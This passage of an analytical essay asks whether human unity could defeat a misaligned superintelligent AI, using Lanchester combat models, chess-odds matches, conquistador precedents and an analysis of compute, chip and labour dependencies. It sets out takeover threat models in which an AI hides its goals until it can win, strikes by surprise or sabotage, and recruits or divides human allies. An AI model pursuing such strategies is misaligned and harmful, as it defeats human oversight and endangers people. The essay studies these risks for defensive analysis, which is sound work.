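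Even if the AI would very probably win a war whether or not humanity united, unity could still get people a better settlement. Let p be the AI's chance of winning and w the damage the war would do to the AI's interests, as a share of everything at stake. The AI does better by settling than by fighting if the settlement gives it more than p − w. Suppose that against a divided humanity p is 95 per cent and w is 5 per cent. The AI will hold out for 90 per cent, which leaves people at most 10 per cent. If unity cuts p to 90 per cent and raises w to 15 per cent, the AI should settle for 75 per cent, which leaves people up to 25 per cent.

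There are good reasons to doubt that such a bargain would last. As the AI's lead grows, p approaches 100 per cent and w shrinks towards zero, as does the share the AI has reason to leave people. An AI that expects to be stronger next year can sign an agreement now and break it then. Even weak people could remain a threat if they could build another AI with different goals. An AI that plans on a very long timescale might also see the destruction as minor, even if rebuilding took fifty years. If the AI expects its lead to end because people will catch up or learn to control it, waiting puts its advantage at risk, and it may be hard to negotiate a huge transfer of power in the time available. Bargaining is most promising while the AI is strong but unsure of victory, which is also when unity could still affect its chances of winning.

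### One AI against everyone else combined

Another objection to premise 1 is that a single AI would have to outgrow the rest of the world put together. Wealth and power are usually very unequal, but one person, company or country rarely holds most of the total. The 10,000-fold gain in productivity discussed earlier gives an idea of how much a single project would have to improve.

Karnofsky replies that no single AI needs to do this. If AIs work together, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of people. This reply avoids assuming implausible growth, but it makes a demanding assumption about coordination, since AIs built by rival companies for different purposes would all have to take the same side. The historical pattern is also less reassuring if one compares species rather than countries, because humans hold nearly all the power on Earth.

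The objection also depends on the assumption that everyone else would unite. An AI that faced its opponents one at a time might use what it took from the first against the second. So anyone reassured that no AI could outgrow the whole world is already counting on some unity.

### From powerless to unstoppable

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a time after, when it would succeed if it tried. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that there is a wide range between an agent that can do nothing and one that can easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off but it could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to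 pass through this range too, resisting control in some circumstances but not in others, while people notice problems and correct them.

Their point is about making AI safe by trial and error, but it also limits premise 3. If an AI's margin grows continuously from far below 1, it must pass through the range between 1 and u, where unity decides the outcome, before it can exceed u. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow quickly or slowly, they will roast their keepers once fully grown. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons grow up, because dragons don't exist. A more direct answer is that slow growth gives the keepers more time to act while the dragons are small, which makes a difference if the keepers agree to use it.

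People may see no reason to unite while it could still help. A misaligned AI of intermediate strength would have good reason to hide its goals, since people could still shut it down. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance of winning together. So even if an AI gained strength slowly over years, the conflict could begin abruptly, at a moment the AI chose because uniting would no longer save people.

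## How large the gap must be before unity stops mattering

A united humanity loses only if the AI's margin exceeds u, the factor by which uniting multiplies human strength. A simple combat model gives a value for u and shows what u depends on.

### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and, independently, the Russian M. Osipov wrote equations for a battle in which every fighter can see and aim at the enemy. Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemy units firing at it. Suppose humanity has H units, and the AI has A units that each do e times as much damage as a human one. Then

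dH/dt = −eA and dA/dt = −H.

In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) divides one equation by the other and integrates to show that H² − eA² stays constant throughout the battle. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. The stronger side wins, and the difference is the strength it has left. Numbers matter so much because a larger force destroys the enemy sooner and so takes less fire.

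Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has 100 units of effectiveness 1 and the AI has 20 units of effectiveness e. If the humans are united, their strength is 100² = 10,000. If they split into five groups of 20 and the AI fights the groups one after another, their strength is 5 × 20² = 2,000. The AI's strength is 20²e = 400e.

| Effectiveness e | AI's strength | Against a united humanity | Against five groups in turn |
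|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,600 | Humans win and keep 92 of 100 units | Humans win and keep 20 of 100 units |
| 10 | 4,000 | Humans win and keep 77 of 100 units | AI wins and keeps 14 of 20 units |
| 30 | 12,000 | AI wins and keeps 8 of 20 units | AI wins and keeps 18 of 20 units |

Unity decides who wins if e is between 5 and 25. Under the square law, splitting a force into k equal groups divides its strength by k, so u equals the number of groups. Real powers are unequal, so u is smaller than the number of powers. If two powers have 40 units each and the rest of the world has 20, their combined strength is 1,600 + 1,600 + 400 = 3,600 when divided and 10,000 when united, so u is about 2.8. An alliance of only the two large powers would raise the total from 3,600 to 6,800, providing half the gain from complete unity.

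Unity also matters when it doesn't change the winner. At e = 4, a divided humanity survives only because the AI runs out of units while destroying the fourth group. At e = 30, the AI wins either way but loses 12 of its 20 units to a united humanity and only 2 to a divided one. Unity can therefore increase the AI's losses even when it cannot prevent the AI from winning, which might make an AI prefer a bargain to a war. These losses would deter only an AI that cannot easily replace them. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) notes that the equations describe a closed system without reinforcements, but an AI with spare computers and factories could make more units. Because the AI's strength also grows with the square of its numbers, at e = 10 it would need only 32 units instead of 20 to beat a united humanity.

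A coalition needs A√e units to destroy the AI. At e = 10 that is 63 units, so four of the five groups are enough. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, give a formula for the losses that a losing force inflicts before it is destroyed. One group would destroy 1 of the AI's 20 units, two would destroy 4.5, and three almost 14. Four would destroy all 20 and have 49 units left. A partial alliance can achieve very little until it is nearly large enough to win. At e = 20 the coalition needs 89 units, so it can lose the war if a single group stays out.

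Division hurts the humans here because the AI can fight the groups one after another. MacKay points out that if both armies split up and fight identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in one large battle. At e = 10, if five groups each fought four AI units simultaneously, all five would win, even without a common command. In this model, people benefit from unity because it means they fight at the same time.

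### When numbers count for less

Lanchester's second law describes hand-to-hand combat, in which a crowd cannot all reach the same opponent. It also fits artillery that fires blindly into an area. Under this law, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, so concentrating forces gives no advantage. Five separate groups of 20 have the same total strength as a united humanity, 100. The AI's strength is 20e, so it wins whenever e is above 5. At e = 10, where unity decided the outcome under the square law, the AI now wins with 10 units left whether people unite or not.

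MacKay also describes a more general model by Bracken, in which strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers to the power α. It follows that

u = k^(α − 1).

For five groups, u is 5 when α is 2, about 2.2 when α is 1.5, and 1 when α is 1. It is unclear from battle records which value of α to use. MacKay reports that one analysis of a range of battles implies an α of 0.7, at which fighting together would make people weaker. But the best-fitting values differ enormously from battle to battle, and MacKay considers this type of model of little use for predicting a particular battle.

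Terrain affects the exponent. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* describes simulated battles in a video game and real ones between ants. On complicated ground, small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ones. *Ant warfare*, an account of the research by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, explains that tunnels and alleyways make it hard for a large army to surround its opponents. Similarly, if people could reach an AI only through a few well-guarded entrances, most of a united army would have to wait outside.

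Far superior weapons can have a similar effect even in the open. MacKay considers a few excellent fighters against a great many poor ones. At first the few find targets everywhere, while the many cannot use their advantage in numbers. At e = 10, a united humanity would shrink from 100 units to 37 by the time the AI had lost half of its 20. If the square law applied from then on, people would still win narrowly. They would lose once e passed about 11, so unity would decide the outcome only for values of e between 5 and 11, instead of between 5 and 25.

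A large alliance may also fight less well than its members do separately. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews conflicts between groups of animals and finds that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys are an exception, probably because big groups spread out and have trouble acting together. In the example above, uniting multiplies strength by five, so coordination problems would have to reduce each unit's effectiveness by four fifths to cancel the gain, or by just over half if α were 1.5.

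All these versions assume that both sides shoot and lose units. In a surprise attack, the attacker destroys part of the enemy before anyone shoots back. If an AI with e = 10 disabled half of a united humanity's units at the start, the rest would have a strength of 2,500 against the AI's 4,000, and the AI would win a war it would otherwise have lost. Sabotage depends on access, so an AI that switched off a power grid with a stolen password would lose nothing, however many soldiers opposed it. A disease would not harm the AI, and every additional person would be another possible carrier. Unity could still help against each of these, through shared warnings, common security standards or a joint search for a vaccine, but the size of the united force would be a poor guide to who would win.

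### Skill against material in chess

The model treats an AI's intelligence as a multiplier on its firepower, and nobody knows how large that multiplier would be. Chess at least allows a direct comparison of skill with resources, because a much stronger player can give odds, which means starting with pieces missing.

In 2023 the blogger titotal tried this against the chess engine Stockfish in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess skill, predict that a player rated d points below an opponent will average 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. titotal was rated about 1,100 and Stockfish an estimated 3,549, so titotal should have scored about one point in 1.3 million games.

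| Stockfish plays without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game |
| A rook | One win in about 50 games |
| Two bishops | Two wins in four games |
| The queen | Nine wins in ten games |

titotal won by avoiding large blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. A player with 39 points of material against 30 has 30 per cent more, but after both sides lose their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50 per cent. The extra rook helped much less than the extra bishops, though its nominal value is almost as high, because a rook starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time the rook could move freely, most of the lead had gone. Human reserves that arrive late could be wasted in the same way.

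titotal concluded that there is always some disadvantage that intelligence cannot overcome. But Stockfish was a poor test of how large it must be, since it looks for the best move against a perfect opponent and makes no special effort to trick a weak one. A separate group of developers has since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, into bots specifically for playing people at odds. Lichess, the free website where the bots play, explains that they avoid exchanges, even at the cost of a worse position, and steer towards positions that people rarely meet.

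These bots have beaten some of the best players in the world. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second, lost 14–2 with an extra knight (*Man and machine*, The Spectator, 2025). *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025) quotes figures showing that players in the world's top 50 had previously scored 4 per cent in 80 such games, without a win. Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, although an earlier match with an extra queen, played even faster, ended in a draw, according to Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Kaufman, who holds the highest title in chess, grandmaster, runs the bots on home computers.

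In most of these games each player had only three minutes plus two seconds per move, which favours a machine. People do much better with more time. In a post quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman reports that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against Leela with an extra knight in January 2025, winning two, losing one and drawing five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which people had an extra rook. The bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, mostly against players well below grandmaster level. Nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97 per cent. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a strong grandmaster needs an extra knight for an even match, while a player one title lower needs an extra rook. At rook odds, people played about 600 rating points better in slow games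 than in fast ones.

The most recent result is from March 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which the bot gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast players, finally won by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on the first day.

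The necessary handicap depends on how well the stronger side exploits its opponent's mistakes. An amateur with an extra queen easily beat Stockfish, but Kaufman now thinks that breaking even with the queen-odds bot in fast games takes almost the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put each point of missing material at roughly 70 rating points, which makes a queen worth about 630. By titotal's calculation, a queen was worth about 2,800 against Stockfish. Elo arithmetic is crude across such large gaps, but the difference suggests that a handicap that is safe against an opponent that isn't trying to exploit human weaknesses may not be enough against one that is.

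Even the specialised bots have limits. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about 15 ordinary games in their life, reports that after nine attempts they beat a bot that lacked both bishops and both knights. The commenter suggests that superhuman search is much more powerful when there are many possible moves. With only a queen and two rooks, the bot had few ways to set traps, and the commenter could check the dangerous ones. Taking resources from an AI could likewise make its intelligence less useful, as well as leaving it with less to fight with.

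Repeated attempts helped too. In Lichess' *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, a strong amateur describes scoring barely 1 per cent in almost a thousand games with an extra knight. The player eventually won by repeatedly steering towards the same ending and correcting one mistake at a time. This worked because the bot kept repeating its plan and a defeat meant nothing worse than lost sleep, but people fighting a misaligned AI could not count on either condition.

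### Kasparov against the World

An extra queen gives a player more force but no better ideas. A separate hope is that humanity could match a superintelligence by thinking together, and a 1999 chess game is relevant to it. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day for each move, discussed it online, heard suggestions from four young experts and then voted. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

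The team played far better than most of its members could have done alone, and Kasparov later said that no other game had taken so much effort. But the team's strength did not grow in proportion to its 50,000 players, because a team can play only one move at a time and can do no better than choose the best idea that anyone has. This is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, except that the team may vote for a worse idea. Near the end of the game, advice from Irina Krush, one of the team's leading analysts, reached the voters too late, and they chose another move. Kasparov also read the team's public discussions during the game, as an AI might read the messages of people planning against it.

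One game is weak evidence, particularly as Kasparov had the slight advantage of moving first. The gap in skill was also small by today's standards, since current engines are rated hundreds of points above any human champion. If pooling could not quite make up for Kasparov's lead, it is unlikely to make up for a much larger one when everyone must agree on a single move. Large numbers of people could make more difference in work they can divide, such as searching thousands of data centres at once.

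### Where the comparison with chess fails

The rules of chess prevent a player from inventing a new piece or unplugging the opponent. In a real conflict, the freedom to invent would favour the AI, and the freedom to unplug the opponent would favour people, at least while they controlled the AI's electricity and computers. titotal remarks that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile on its way to its server farm. Chess players also take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still gets only one move for each of the opponent's. In a real conflict, an AI could act again without waiting for people to respond.

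In chess, both players can see the whole board and know they are playing, so a player with an extra queen always knows whom to use it against. Chess therefore cannot test what happens when an AI hides its goals until it is sure of winning.

The largest difference is that all the pieces on one side in chess obey one player, so the human side in every one of these games was perfectly united in its use of force. The results are therefore evidence about whether a united side with more resources can beat a more intelligent opponent, but not about the effect of disunity. The nearest equivalent to disunity is titotal's rook, which took no part in the early fighting. Stockfish could never turn that rook against titotal, whereas an AI might offer a government money, weapons or protection in return for its help against other governments.

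## What past conquests show about divided and united defenders

Past conquests offer some evidence of how much an attacker gains when the defenders quarrel, which chess cannot test. Small groups of invaders have several times taken over much larger societies, sometimes with help from local people.

### Three small expeditions

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020), is the best-known comparison of past conquests with AI. It covers three early sixteenth-century commanders: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

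| | Invading force | Local allies | Defenders' divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men at first, about 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | Many cities resented Aztec rule |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | None at first, some Inca generals later | Civil war, during an epidemic |
| Afonso, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 men | Allies gained from local conflicts | Rivalries between states, but no civil war or plague |

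Kokotajlo infers that a small force can quickly conquer large parts of the world with technology and cunning only slightly better than its opponents'. Technology alone does not seem to be enough. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. The Spaniards and Portuguese also had experience of conquering unfamiliar places, which the people they attacked lacked. An AI might likewise win with better drone software, cyberattacks and propaganda, without inventing a revolutionary weapon.

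Kokotajlo's figures hold up fairly well. HistoryNet, a military history website, counts 300 Spaniards on the march inland, because Cortés had left others on the coast. It estimates that Spaniards made up no more than 1 per cent of the forces fighting the Aztecs by the end of the war, and Kokotajlo's numbers for the final assault work out to 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. Numbers for the native armies are much less certain, because the conquistadors exaggerated their deeds in the hope of rewards from the Spanish crown. Historians put Pizarro's force at 167 or 168 men. Estimates for Afonso's attack on Malacca in 1511 range from about 1,000 to 2,300 men, including Indian and Chinese auxiliaries, against about 20,000 defenders. But Kokotajlo overstates Afonso's success in thinking that he had carried out the whole Portuguese plan by 1513. Afonso failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until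 1515.

### Who did the conquering

Many historians object to describing these events as victories by a few hundred Europeans. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall argues that native people were central on both sides. Publishers Weekly's review of the book calls the conquest "in many respects a civil war between natives". In a passage included in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012), Restall describes how one people after another joined Cortés on the way to the capital. One of them, the Huejotzincans, went on fighting beside the Spaniards for years, as far away as Guatemala.

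The best evidence for this view comes from the period when Cortés had almost no allies. Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had long resisted the Aztecs, at first treated the Spaniards as enemies. According to HistoryNet, the Tlaxcaltecs drew them into ambushes and later attacked at night, when the Spaniards could not see to use their longer-range weapons. Fifty of the 300 Spaniards died and most of the others were wounded. The Spaniards' porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. Tlaxcala could have destroyed the Spanish force just by keeping it surrounded.

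Tlaxcala's council made an alliance with the Spanish. Two of the confederacy's four rulers were rivals, and one had withdrawn his troops while the other's son was commanding the war against the Spanish. Tlaxcala had also been fighting the Aztecs for nearly sixty years and was slowly losing. Its soldiers had seen that Spanish guns and crossbows could break up a line of infantry, which Tlaxcalan troops could then attack from the sides. Cortés could not defeat even Tlaxcala, and Tlaxcala could not defeat the Aztecs alone, but together they took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in less than two years.

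Even the Spaniards' technology depended on local help. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests and being surprised by the importance of a small fleet that a Spanish shipbuilder organised for the lake around Tenochtitlan. The fleet may have been necessary for victory. Its timbers came from Tlaxcala, and thousands of local porters carried them over the mountains.

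The conquest also looks less lopsided when the allies are counted. Cortés began with 500 men against an empire of several million people. But by Kokotajlo's figures, the attackers in the final assault had anywhere from about a quarter as many fighters as the defenders to two and a half times as many. If the allies had fought for the Aztecs instead, 1,000 Spaniards would have faced at least 160,000 warriors. Under Lanchester's square law, each Spaniard would have needed to be more than 25,000 times as effective as a native warrior for the Spaniards to win.

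Pizarro's first success fits this reading less well, because the Incas' obedience to a single ruler let him paralyse their empire by capturing one man. Without native troops, his men ambushed the emperor Atahualpa and a retinue of several thousand, most of them unarmed. The rest of the Inca army held back, probably from shock and for fear of getting the emperor killed, and Pizarro then gave orders through him for months. A commenter under Kokotajlo's follow-up adds that the Spaniards had more trouble with the Maya, whose many small states gave them no such target. The last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697. Defenders can therefore gain from fighting together and still lose because they put all authority in one place.

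Pizarro needed allies later, however. In 1536 a huge Inca army besieged about 190 Spaniards in Cuzco. Fewer than 1,000 Andean allies supported them at first, but more than 4,000 did later in the siege, including relatives of the rebel emperor. Without these allies, the Spaniards would probably have lost.

Allies mattered in Asia too. In *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia*, Scammell (1980) attributes European success largely to the skilful use of local conflicts. At Goa, Afonso de Albuquerque recruited everyone from musicians to mercenaries with war elephants. In the article *Myths of military revolution* and the book *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that European armies overseas lacked most of the innovations that had transformed war within Europe. He thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution partly by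 finding local allies, but above all by deferring to states that were too strong for them. In a passage from the book quoted by the New York Journal of Books, he writes that they knew they "stood little chance of mastering foes" with far superior forces.

In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process" in which the invader persuades people to obey by looking like a more promising ruler than its rivals. It beats those rivals one at a time and recruits new allies after each victory. Kokotajlo argues that an AI could therefore take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors are a good example of this, but only because their opponents did not unite. Kokotajlo's explanation of how they won therefore makes division among the defenders more important.

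The main disagreement is about how easily the defenders could have united. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo rejects the idea that the Tlaxcaltecs were traitors, because they had no common cause with the Aztecs to betray. They also misjudged the kind of empire they were helping. A victorious Mexican city usually took tribute and left local rulers and religions alone, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct control. Still, Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, so the alliance was not an obvious mistake from its point of view. A united resistance would have required old enemies to see that the Spaniards were the greater danger while there were still only a few hundred of them.

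Better information alone might have brought this about. Kokotajlo found that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs, while Pizarro had talked to Cortés before setting out. Kokotajlo thinks that if the Aztecs had watched the Spaniards in the Caribbean for twenty years beforehand, they would probably have crushed Cortés and several much larger invasions. A conquest might then have taken centuries, if it happened at all.

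### Disease and disorder

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that European diseases, not European skill, had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo responded by limiting the original claim to times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew that limit after reading three long history books.

Kokotajlo argues that Afonso won without any epidemic, and that smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies, including prominent Tlaxcaltecs. Before smallpox arrived, Cortés had held the emperor captive and, by Kokotajlo's account, ruled Mexico for several months. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's chance of winning without the disease above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. Even a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover would be alarming, but a figure that low also means that disease may have decided the outcome in Mexico.

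Disease can help an invader by dividing the defenders as well as by reducing their numbers. When smallpox killed leaders allied with Cortés, he could help friendly successors into power, so deaths among his allies did not necessarily offset deaths among his enemies. In Peru, an epidemic that killed the emperor helped to start the war between his sons, although historians doubt that the disease was smallpox. A society that has lost nine tenths of its people may still greatly outnumber a few hundred invaders, but it may no longer have a leader whom people obey.

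Kokotajlo also replies that disorder is common. Civil wars, rebellions and wars between great powers can give an outsider local allies, so a patient invader would not need a plague. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with AI, but in making it Kokotajlo concedes that the conquerors needed disorder of some kind, which is most of what Restall and Sharman claim.

### Quarrels among the conquerors

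The invaders were divided too. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. Pizarro's followers fought a civil war before they had secured Peru. Afonso's enemies included some Portuguese deserters, and rivals at home eventually had him removed from office. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Europeans off against one another, and suggests that the Europeans were presumably "united in the ways that mattered".

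Whether a quarrel weakened one side probably depended mostly on whether the losers would help the enemy. The Spaniards who came to arrest Cortés were not there to protect the Aztecs, and after he defeated them, the survivors joined his army and strengthened it. The Tlaxcaltecs and Aztecs, by contrast, had been enemies for generations, and the losing side had much to gain from an outsider. People facing an AI could likewise disagree about many things without weakening their defense, as long as nobody tried to win a disagreement by helping the AI.

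Kokotajlo draws the more worrying conclusion that several AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other. That is possible if AIs resemble the Spaniards in this respect. But the Spaniards shared a religion, a king and a language, and none of them could expect to do better under Aztec rule. AIs with different goals might not have so much in common.

### Defenders who fought together

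If division was a condition of conquest, united defenders should usually have won, at least while the invaders' advantage was small. In an early test, around 1570, several Asian states cooperated to drive out the Portuguese and failed. The sultan of Bijapur besieged Goa for almost a year with about 100,000 men, many of them labourers, but the city held out with an initial garrison of 650 soldiers and 3,000 militia. By then the Portuguese had spent sixty years fortifying Goa, and their ships could bring in more men. The region was also not fully united. When Aceh attacked Malacca in 1568, the sultan of neighbouring Johor helped the Portuguese. A similar alliance against Afonso's first few ships might have done better.

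Two African battles at the end of the nineteenth century offer a clearer comparison, because the attackers had a small advantage in weapons in one and a very large advantage in the other. The numbers below are rounded, and those for Ethiopian and Mahdist troops are rough estimates.

| | Adwa, 1 March 1896 | Omdurman, 2 September 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| Invaders | About 17,700 Italian and Eritrean troops with 56 guns | About 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with 80 guns and 44 machine guns, including those on gunboats |
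| Defenders | About 100,000 Ethiopians, most with rifles | About 52,000 Mahdists, mostly with spears and swords |
| Invaders killed | About 6,000 | 48 |
| Defenders killed | 4,000 to 7,000 | About 11,000 |

Before the battle of Adwa, the Italian government hoped that Ethiopia's provincial rulers would desert the emperor, Menelik II. Most of them brought him their armies instead, and two northern chiefs who had been fighting for Italy changed sides a few weeks before the battle. Menelik had also spent years buying modern rifles and artillery, some of it from Italy. France and Russia were willing to arm him because they were competing with other European powers for influence in Africa. Menelik thus did what Kokotajlo had wondered about and exploited the foreigners' divisions.

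The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, sent his brigades forward at night over ground they did not know. They lost contact with each other, and the Ethiopians defeated them one after another, so this time the invaders suffered from fighting separately. Ethiopia's unity was also temporary, because Menelik's army was running out of food and would soon have had to disperse. Baratieri knew this and wanted to wait, but his government and his officers pressed him to attack.

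The Mahdist state in Sudan had similar advantages in organisation but not in weapons. Its ruler, the Khalifa Abdullahi, sent tens of thousands of men across open ground in daylight. Artillery and machine guns killed about a fifth of the army and stopped most of the rest before they could use their spears. More than 200 Mahdists died for every enemy soldier killed, so a second army of the same size would probably have lost too.

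Better coordination might have helped a little. The Mahdists attacked in succession, and one large force reached an exposed brigade just after the brigade had beaten off another. If the two forces had arrived together, they might have overrun it. Some of the Khalifa's commanders had also urged a night attack. Darkness had protected the Tlaxcaltecs from Spanish weapons, and it might have done more for the Mahdists than another 50,000 men. When the gap in weapons is very large, an additional ally may help most by contributing a way of fighting that makes those weapons less useful.

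The two battles differed in more than weapons. The Ethiopians outnumbered their opponents by more than five to one, and the Mahdists by only two to one. Italy also made serious mistakes, whereas Herbert Kitchener, who led the Anglo-Egyptian army at Omdurman, had prepared for more than two years. The Mahdists were not fully united either, since some Sudanese whom the Khalifa had treated brutally fought for Kitchener. Even so, it is hard to explain by numbers or politics alone why only 48 of Kitchener's soldiers died. Ethiopia's unity mattered because its soldiers had weapons that worked against the Italians, while the Mahdists mostly lacked effective weapons.

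### Which cases to count

Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking his examples. The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and the search that turned up Afonso began with a prediction that other such conquerors would exist. But a search for successful conquerors will miss those who failed. Even Afonso was wounded in a disastrous attack on Calicut in 1510 and had to retreat from Goa a few months after first taking it. When a listener at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo thought that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and died of hunger or similar causes, but he did not know about the rest of the world. Sharman's argument suggests a larger gap in the record, since Europeans who expected to lose to a powerful Asian state usually asked it for permission to trade instead of fighting.

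Ethiopia's victory at Adwa can also mislead, because it is famous partly for being exceptional. European armies defeated most of the African states they attacked in the late nineteenth century, so Adwa alone would make unity look far more effective than it usually was. Almost every large society also has some internal quarrel that historians can blame after a defeat. Showing that division caused the conquests would require comparing how often divided and united societies lost to invaders with a similar advantage, including in little-known invasions.

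A superintelligence might have a far greater advantage than any of these invaders. Kitchener's advantage already made numbers nearly useless in an open battle, and there is no reason to expect defenders to fare better against a larger one. Kokotajlo's cases are therefore most informative about an AI that is only somewhat more capable than its opponents and would still need to recruit some of them.

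Even Kitchener depended on local people before the battle. About two thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, and much of his army's food and ammunition came over a desert railway that Egyptian workers had helped build. Had Egypt been able to refuse, Britain would have needed a much larger British force and might have decided that Sudan was not worth conquering. Uniting Sudan would not have let the Khalifa cut off this help, because the help that mattered came from outside Sudan. A misaligned AI might similarly depend on a country that did not see itself as part of the conflict.

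Ethiopia's united defenders won at Adwa, and Italy accepted the country's independence. Nearly forty years later, in 1935, Italy invaded again with a much larger army, aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months. A defeated AI that improved quickly might need far less time to come back stronger, unless people used their first victory to stop it from rebuilding.

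## Resources an AI needs early on and who could withhold them

Any misaligned AI would start out on computers that people own, power and repair, which is the basis of the first reply to the argument that a united humanity would lose. An AI that cannot run without human help would fail if everyone refused to help, however much more intelligent it was. How much this helps humanity depends on how complete the refusal would have to be and how long the AI would need people.

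### What people supply

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large companies for their computing power. All five owners are American, so a handful of executives and one government could in principle withhold most of the world's AI computers.

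If ownership stays as concentrated as it was in 2025, owners outside the big five, who hold the other 29 per cent, could still run 10 to 48 million of the 33 to 167 million highly capable AI systems that Li and Bye estimate could be running by the end of 2027.

Chip production is even more concentrated. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the market for making chips to other firms' designs at 72.5 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC. These shares include chips for phones and PCs as well as for AI. If TSMC stopped deliveries, an AI could not grow much over the following years. The chips already in data centres would keep working, however, so people would have to reach the data centres to stop an AI within days.

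People could also cut off an AI's electricity. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants that supply AI systems. A grid operator can disconnect a data centre or a region without asking anybody abroad, but a foreign government that wants the power off has to persuade the operator or attack the power lines.

Labour may be the hardest of these resources for an AI to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. In the same piece, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, lists jobs that are hard to automate completely, such as mining, logging and crawling under buildings to connect cables. If an AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry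 vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

An AI that needed 40 million workers would need only one person in 200, and it could probably find that many who would work for good pay. People have an advantage because the jobs are specific and scattered, so a few thousand technicians in Taiwan could do more by refusing than a billion people elsewhere. This advantage could shrink, though. Lee agrees that an AI might one day direct workers through cameras and earpieces, supplying all the expertise itself, a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply. Almost any willing person could then do the work. Cotra adds that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few defectors or victims of coercion could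 be enough to sustain it.

### Why one host may be enough

Withholding a resource from an AI works only if every supplier refuses. But an AI needs several resources at once, and losing any essential one would stop it. People therefore have the best chance if they concentrate on the essential resource with the fewest suppliers.

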